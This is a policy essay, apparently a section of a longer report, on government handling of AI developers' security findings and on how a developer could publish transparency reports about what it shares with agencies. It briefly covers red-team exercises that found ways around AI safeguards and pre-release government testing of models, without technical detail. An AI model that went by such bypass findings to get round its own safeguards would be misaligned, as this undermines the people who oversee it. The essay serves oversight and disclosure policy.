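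In the autumn, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

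On November 30 Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against post-quantum methods, which outside experts considered impractical. Two days later the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a joint statement in which the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat."

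The government did not name the companies or the affected systems. An official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers but would not say who had made it, according to Hindustan Times' reprint of the story, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The same day, eight technology companies issued a statement supporting the warning, WSOC-TV reported in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the statement but did not publicly confirm until three days later that their own findings had prompted the warning.

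Meanwhile, others who knew about the discovery were more open. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the discovery was "a big deal", though he could not give all the details. He advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

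Without an official account, rumors spread. Some people speculated that Anthropic had broken RSA, and others that AI was close to solving P versus NP, an open problem with consequences for cryptography. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a five-paragraph joint statement.

| What the companies disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|
| Researchers at each company separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. | Which models they were, how the researchers found the weaknesses, and exactly when |
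| The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. | Which cryptographic methods have the weaknesses |
| The weaknesses leave NIST's newer standards intact, and the public faces no immediate danger. | How much computing power an attack would take |
| The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. | The date they told it, and whether officials asked them to leave anything out |
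| They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their models. | Whether the NSA asked them to pause the research, and whether they did |

The companies also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Customers will eventually be able to check that promise, but not whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies are withholding the exact timeline.

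The companies acknowledged withholding both their methods and the timeline. They had a good reason to withhold the methods, which an attacker could use, but it is less clear how an attacker would benefit from knowing when the companies reported to the government. Because the companies consulted officials about the contents, readers cannot tell whether the companies or the government chose each omission.

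The companies' position on the reported pause is ambiguous. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as an apparent sign that they were continuing their tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They also defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. But a company that had handed the work to a small team coordinating with the NSA could have said the same things. VandeHei reported the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

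The White House reposted the statement on X alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that praised cooperation between the companies and the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the two sides as coordinating to calm fears about encryption. Google had taken part in the private talks but did not sign the December 5 statement, so its customers learned of its role from the press.

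The first measurable reaction came from investors. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies lost value that week and shares in cybersecurity companies rose, according to cna.gr's *OpenAI, Anthropic επιβεβαιώνουν βασικά ελαττώματα στην κρυπτογράφηση*, a Greek news report. These price changes reflect fear about encryption and do not measure whether customers trusted OpenAI and Anthropic more or less for going to the government first.

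### Government testing and restricted releases

The public knows somewhat more about cases in which the government restricted a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Reuters saw the letter, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order was an export control, unrelated to Section 702 directives.

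*Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models and announced the order in a blog post the same day. In the post, which a gag order would have prohibited, the company wrote that, as it understood the matter, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

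Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reported that, according to an Axios source, officials had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The source also said Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the launch. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quoted an Axios report that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that officials had not objected.

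Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told the public that the government had requested this. It had also given the government the partners' names, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. OpenAI expected a general release within weeks and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default."

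Both companies had to offer some explanation, because customers would have noticed that a model had vanished or that they could not use a new one. Customers would not notice if the government blocked a model before anyone had heard of it. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name and which may include the June cases. He also reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and he compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime."

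CAISI used to provide a second source of information by publishing assessments of the models it tested. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The order, which President Trump had signed on June 2, set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their models. The White House also had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued testing for the government, but outsiders could no longer compare its results with the companies' own accounts.

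### Classified contracts

AI developers have announced their largest security contracts but have disclosed little about the work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In June 2025 Anthropic said that agencies working at the highest level of national security were already using Claude Gov, a version of its model that is less likely to refuse to work with classified documents.

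The terms of such contracts became public mainly because of a dispute between the parties. In early 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic insisted on excluding uses such as mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. The department cut off the company and labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars it from American military business, and Anthropic sued (Katz, 2026, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*).

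In April Axios reported that the NSA, which belongs to the same department, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview anyway. Anthropic had disclosed that it limited the model to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release, but it had named only 12 of them. One of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The public thus learned of the most sensitive known customer from a leak.

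OpenAI also signed an agreement with the Department of War in 2026 and described some of its terms. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeated these limits on July 8, when the company published principles for all its security work. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped draft the principles.

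OpenAI's principles define domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of others within its jurisdiction, which excludes Section 702 targets such as the shipping agent in Dubai. The company also states that it does not rule out intelligence operations as such, so an NSA analyst could probably use an OpenAI model to sort the agent's messages. But the principles prohibit letting a model decide that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, so a person would have to choose the agent as a target.

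The valve manufacturer in Ohio has only slightly more protection. OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, but an FBI search for the manufacturer's name under court-approved rules is authorized. This wording would give little support to critics who want a warrant for such searches.

The principles are also looser than the contract in one respect. OpenAI described the contract as barring the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles allow a weapon to act without a person approving each action, as long as people make informed decisions about its targets, area and duration of use. OpenAI considers the two consistent, but outsiders cannot check this without the full contract.

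OpenAI plans to build up precedents as it applies the principles to particular contracts. It has promised to share them within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, but has not promised to publish them or to count the projects it accepts and refuses. OpenAI accepts that it may have a limited view of how agencies use its models in highly sensitive settings, so it may not have all the information such a count would require.

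## Whether public reporting can protect developers who share findings

PRISM is a discouraging precedent for AI developers that volunteer findings to security agencies. Google's transparency reports did not protect it in 2013 because they left out FISA demands. OpenAI and Anthropic were in much the same position in December 2026 because their reports did not cover the cryptography findings they had given the government.

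### How far the PRISM comparison holds

Suppose an AI developer, Eastmodel, finds in testing that its unreleased model can break into a widely used hospital records system, and tells the NSA. The table compares Eastmodel's position with that of Northmail, the fictional mail company, under a Section 702 directive.

| | Northmail under a directive | Eastmodel sharing a finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency receives | Customers' messages | The company's own research |
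| Who starts the exchange | The government | Eastmodel, or an agency that asks |
| Whether the company can refuse | Only by winning in the FISA Court | Yes, though refusal may have costs |
| Volume | Hundreds or thousands of selectors | A few findings of very unequal importance |
| Who may suffer | Targets and the people who write to them | Anyone who depends on the flawed system |
| What the company may publish | One of four sets of bands | Whatever contracts, classification and its own caution leave open |

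The two companies' positions are most alike after they hand over the information. Northmail cannot see which messages an analyst reads, and Eastmodel cannot see whether the NSA warns hospitals about the flaw or keeps it for its own use. Each company can describe only its own part in the exchange. If the public first learns of the exchange from a leak, anything the company says afterward will sound like an excuse.

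Because Eastmodel chose to contact the NSA, it could not say, as Facebook and Microsoft did in 2013, that it only obeyed binding orders. But it would usually be under no gag order, so it could immediately explain what it had shared.

Numbers would also help Eastmodel less than they helped Microsoft, which could reassure customers in 2014 that the government had asked about only a tiny share of their accounts. If Eastmodel reports three findings, a reader cannot tell whether it made four that year or 10,000. One weakness in the mathematics behind online banking also matters more than a thousand bugs in obscure programs. A useful report would have to describe the important findings, which are the ones an agency is most likely to want to keep secret.

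The comparison also makes sharing look more voluntary than it may be. The executive order of June 2, 2026, disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. The order's voluntary process gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to its review window and the classified benchmarks the NSA will run. A developer that declines to share knows that officials can use export controls, as they did against Anthropic ten days after the order.

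### What the law leaves open

The reporting bands in 50 U.S.C. § 1874 cover only FISA demands and national security letters, so Eastmodel may publish the exact number of findings it volunteers, including zero. Contracts, classification and its own caution limit what it can publish.

Parties to a strict contract can change it quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The companies feared that attackers would target them and wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, so Anthropic put confidentiality protections into the agreements. By May 19 it had loosened them to let partners share findings with other companies, regulators, government agencies, the media or the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share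 Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), a Reuters story.

Developers may meet similar terms at Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The White House created it under the June order. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defense, manage it. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check the liability and confidentiality terms before taking part. If those terms barred a company from revealing what it had submitted, they would restrict Eastmodel's report more than section 1874 does.

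Classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The NSA can classify its analysis of the hospital flaw and its plans to use the flaw, but it has a much weaker claim over notes that Eastmodel's researchers wrote before they contacted the agency. Disclosure is harder in practice for staff with security clearances, because they have signed nondisclosure agreements and may hear secrets in the same meeting where they present their own work. Information normally stays classified for ten years, and an official can extend that to 25, as Bress and VanDyke noted in the Twitter ruling.

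Eastmodel's own caution may restrict it more than anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and exact timelines from their December statement without citing any order that required them to.

If the government tried to silence Eastmodel, the company's best argument would rest on *Butterworth v. Smith*, the case of the Florida grand jury witness. Like the witness, Eastmodel had its information before it dealt with the government, whereas Twitter got its figures only from the government. By that reasoning, Eastmodel could publish the finding and the date it told the NSA, but not what the NSA said in reply. No court has decided whether this argument works for a company that shares its research.

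A request to delay publication is harder to classify. Eastmodel knows about it only because an official made it, much as Twitter knew about its orders, but the request concerns Eastmodel's speech about its own research. If the company could not disclose the request, officials could suppress a finding and conceal that they had done so.

The government would have strong replies. The witness won the right to speak only after the grand jury's term had ended, so a court might accept a temporary ban on disclosure while vendors fix a flaw. The Twitter judges also repeated the Supreme Court's view that no government interest is more compelling than national security. If Eastmodel had signed a confidentiality agreement, the case might depend on that agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review.

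Eastmodel's position would weaken further if the government did more of the testing. The company knows the result independently when its own researchers measure how well a model breaks into networks, but it can learn the score on a classified NSA benchmark only from the agency. A developer that wants to keep its right to publish should therefore run its own test first and record the result and the date.

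### A specimen report

Eastmodel might publish the following table for January to June 2027. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of finding | Number | Government recipients | Purpose | Days from telling the government to telling affected vendors | Publications delayed at an agency's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in other companies' software | 9 | CISA | Repair | 0 for seven findings, 4 and 11 for the others | 1, for 30 days |
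| Dangerous abilities of Eastmodel's models | 3 | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit | Evaluation before release | No vendor affected | 1, for 21 days |
| Ways around Eastmodel's safeguards | 2 | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Joint testing | No vendor affected | 0 |
| Weakness in a cryptographic method | 1 | NSA | Assessment of the risk | 62 | 1, still delayed |
| Total | 15 | | | | 3 |

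Below the table, Eastmodel would explain that it reported another 240 software flaws directly to vendors without telling any agency, so the government received 9 of 249, or about 1 in 28. It would also disclose that it refused one of four agency requests to delay a publication and declined one agency's request to pause a line of research.

The column on vendors matters most because it shows how long an agency knew about a weakness while the people who could fix it did not. The gaps for the ten findings that affected vendors averaged 7.7 days, with a median of zero, even though the NSA knew about the cryptographic weakness for two months before the affected vendors did. Eastmodel should list the gaps one by one, or at least publish the longest, because an average or median can hide a long delay.

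The columns on recipients and purpose are less reliable because an agency can pass on a finding Eastmodel shared and use it for something else. If Eastmodel reported a flaw through Gold Eagle, the recipients would include the Department of War, which the NSA is part of.

If the government classifies the cryptographic item, the effect on the report depends on whether officials treat only the details as secret or also the fact that Eastmodel shared such a finding.

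| | Nothing classified | Details classified | Existence classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings shared | 15 | 15, one without details | 14 |
| Longest gap before vendors knew | 62 days | 11 days, excluding one finding | 11 days |
| Average gap | 7.7 days | 1.7 days, excluding one finding | 1.7 days |
| Publications delayed | 3 | 2, excluding one finding | 2 |

If the finding's existence is classified, readers see a report that looks complete but omits its most important item, as Google's readers did before June 2013. Eastmodel could state in every report that the totals exclude anything it may not lawfully disclose. That would keep the report honest, but because the statement would always appear, readers couldn't use it to tell when a finding had been withheld. A report that acknowledges one finding without giving details would be much better for readers. Eastmodel should try to get officials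 to accept this kind of disclosure before any classified item exists, when they can agree without confirming anything.

### Four dangers

A report would help most if the public suspected Eastmodel of sharing more than it had. If Eastmodel had published a report listing one cryptographic weakness and its recipient before the December 2026 rumors about broken encryption, journalists could have checked the rumors against it. But the report might also have started the rumors months earlier, before officials had any advice to offer. And a report written by Eastmodel cannot persuade readers who think Eastmodel is lying.

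A public report offers less protection when the danger is that an agency will use a finding to attack someone. American agencies use a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for their own use. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were reconsiderations from earlier years, so agencies had apparently kept those at first. According to the statute on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review appears in a classified report to Congress, so the public cannot calculate what share they disclosed. Agencies can also leave some flaws out of the process altogether, as the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per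 First-Ever Report*.

The fear of attack is plausible. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, citing another outlet's anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency could use the model against networks in countries including China and Iran.

Eastmodel could promise to tell vendors about a flaw on the same day it tells any agency, and use its report to show whether it had kept the promise. That would remove the agency's head start, but the agency could still use the flaw until users installed a fix, and fixes are slow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. No single vendor could fix a cryptographic method, so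 the head start would matter even more there.

Developers who share findings might also lose foreign customers. After PRISM, the lasting damage came from European privacy law. That law protects personal data, which a finding about a software flaw would rarely contain, so sharing findings probably would not create the same legal problem. Foreign customers would instead object that the US government learns about weaknesses in their systems before they do.

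*AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes a version of this complaint. It argues that if a handful of foreign models can find and fix flaws, the timing of a country's defense "is effectively set elsewhere." The newspaper wants China to build its own models, so it has a motive to stress the danger, but a hospital in Germany or Brazil could reasonably make the same point.

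Eastmodel could address a foreign customer's concerns by showing that it told vendors abroad on the same day as American ones, and that other governments were among the recipients. OpenAI said in July that it had set up cyber partnerships with eight countries and with EU institutions, so sharing with recipients outside the United States is realistic. But an honest report might confirm the customer's fears. In the specimen, American agencies received all 15 findings and a foreign government received two. No report could protect customers from an order like the one in June that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models.

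The remaining danger is that the government demands more. Eastmodel could publish every request it received and every refusal. Northmail cannot do this because it must report in bands. If requests for delay rose from four in one half-year to twelve in the next, Congress and the press could ask why. Experience with Section 702 suggests that this pressure would be weak, because the number of targets has grown almost every year since publication began.

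Reporting could even encourage more demands. If one developer publishes 15 shared findings and another publishes three, officials may ask the second for more. An agency could also offer contracts or early information only to developers that agree not to report. If the government used a gagged FISA order, Eastmodel could report it only in the bands. A Section 702 directive compels help with collecting communications, though, so it is poorly suited to extracting a laboratory's research.

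### A canary for withheld findings

Eastmodel might also publish a canary, such as "Eastmodel is not withholding from any affected vendor a finding that it has shared with a government agency," and remove it if it became untrue. Usually it would not need one, because it could write that an agency had asked for a delay. A canary would be useful when classification or a contract prevents Eastmodel from disclosing the request, as in the version of the specimen that lists 14 findings instead of 15.

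The wording would have to allow for ordinary delays. In the specimen, three findings reached vendors 4, 11 and 62 days after they reached an agency, so the strict sentence would have been untrue three times in six months. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers a possible threshold. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, or once a fix is out, if that comes sooner. If Eastmodel's canary covered only findings withheld for more than 45 days, only the cryptographic weakness would trigger it.

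Anthropic's policy allows an exception for "a compelling security-related reason", which could include an agency's request. A company with such a policy could publish how often it used the exception.

Unlike most warrant canaries, Eastmodel's could give more than one warning, because its sentence describes the present and the company could restore it once vendors knew about the finding. But readers would learn only that something was wrong. Cryptocurrencies fell in the week of the December warning despite official reassurance, and speculation would probably be worse if a leading developer's canary disappeared without explanation. Eastmodel would also have a weaker legal defense than Northmail if it had signed a contract not to reveal the finding "directly or indirectly", because it would have accepted that restriction freely.

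Anthropic's dashboard includes a tool that could serve part of the same purpose with less alarm. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can run the same formula on them and check that the hash matches. If Eastmodel published the hash of its cryptographic finding on the day it told the NSA, it could later prove that it had not rewritten the finding since. It would need to add some random text before computing the hash, because otherwise an outsider could guess at a short finding and test each guess against the hash.

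Anthropic's ledger held 7,349 hashes on November 2. Even if every reported flaw has an entry, more than 2,200 entries were for findings that the company had withdrawn or not yet reported. A finding that an agency wanted to hold back could sit among them unnoticed. The fields Anthropic describes also do not show whether a government agency has received the finding. Eastmodel could add that field so that readers could watch for entries marked "shared with an agency" that stayed unrevealed for months. A ledger of hashes still cannot show a finding that the company never entered.

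### Objections to publishing

Officials would object that such reports help adversaries, as the FBI did in Twitter's case. The objection is partly valid for findings, because a mathematician who knows that someone has found a weakness in a method will search harder for it. Delaying publication addresses much of this concern. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix is available before it publishes full technical details, and Eastmodel could treat software flaws the same way. The government also delays its own figures. Its count for the 2023 fiscal year became public only as the Biden administration was ending, more than a year after that year ended.

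Delaying publication is harder to justify for cryptographic weaknesses, because replacing a method can take years. If Eastmodel waited until every system was safe, it might never publish. A fixed period, such as six months, would be better. An agency that wanted a longer delay would have to ask again, and Eastmodel could count the renewals in its report.

A more damaging objection is that nobody can verify the numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic had found many flaws but almost none had a fix, and that its refusal to release details, in effect asking people to "trust us", was "a big problem". Outsiders have since been able to check some of the figures. About five months after the project began, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws and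 its ledger 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when each finding had appeared. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent as critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

Garrity could make these checks because the maintainers had received the flaws and some details were public. If a finding goes only to the NSA, maintainers don't receive it and no details are public, so Eastmodel would need an outside auditor. The auditor could compare the company's record of what it sent with the agency's record of what it received, and ask vendors when they first heard of the flaws. Seeing the agency's record would require a security clearance and official authority, so the auditor would probably be an inspector general or a congressional committee. In *Strengthening democratic oversight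 in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits to government oversight bodies. That program concerns how governments use AI, but the same bodies could examine what developers share. The evidence would stay with authorized officials, so the public might get only a short statement that the numbers were accurate.

The public cannot rely on agencies to publish their half of the record voluntarily. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST never published its report on the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had withheld the report to avoid conflict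 with the incoming Trump administration.

Critics could also object that companies may report selectively. A company gets good publicity from reporting thousands of bugs in open-source software but not from disclosing an uncomfortable conversation with the NSA, and each company decides what counts as a finding. Agreed formats would reduce this problem, and Congress has already written one for the government. According to the text on GovInfo, the classified yearly report on software flaws must include an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws disclosed and how many of those are known to have been fixed.

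The first public appendix also shows how an agreed format can fail. ODNI wrote that the number of fixed flaws was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect the information. A format for developers would have to require them to record, as well as publish, the dates and recipients.

Developers already share some definitions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. A reporting format based on those three categories would let readers compare companies.

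Officials would probably want to help set any common format, and that format might allow less than a developer can lawfully publish alone. The FBI held Twitter to the terms of a settlement that Twitter had never signed. A developer that prefers exact numbers therefore has a reason to start publishing them before anyone negotiates a format.
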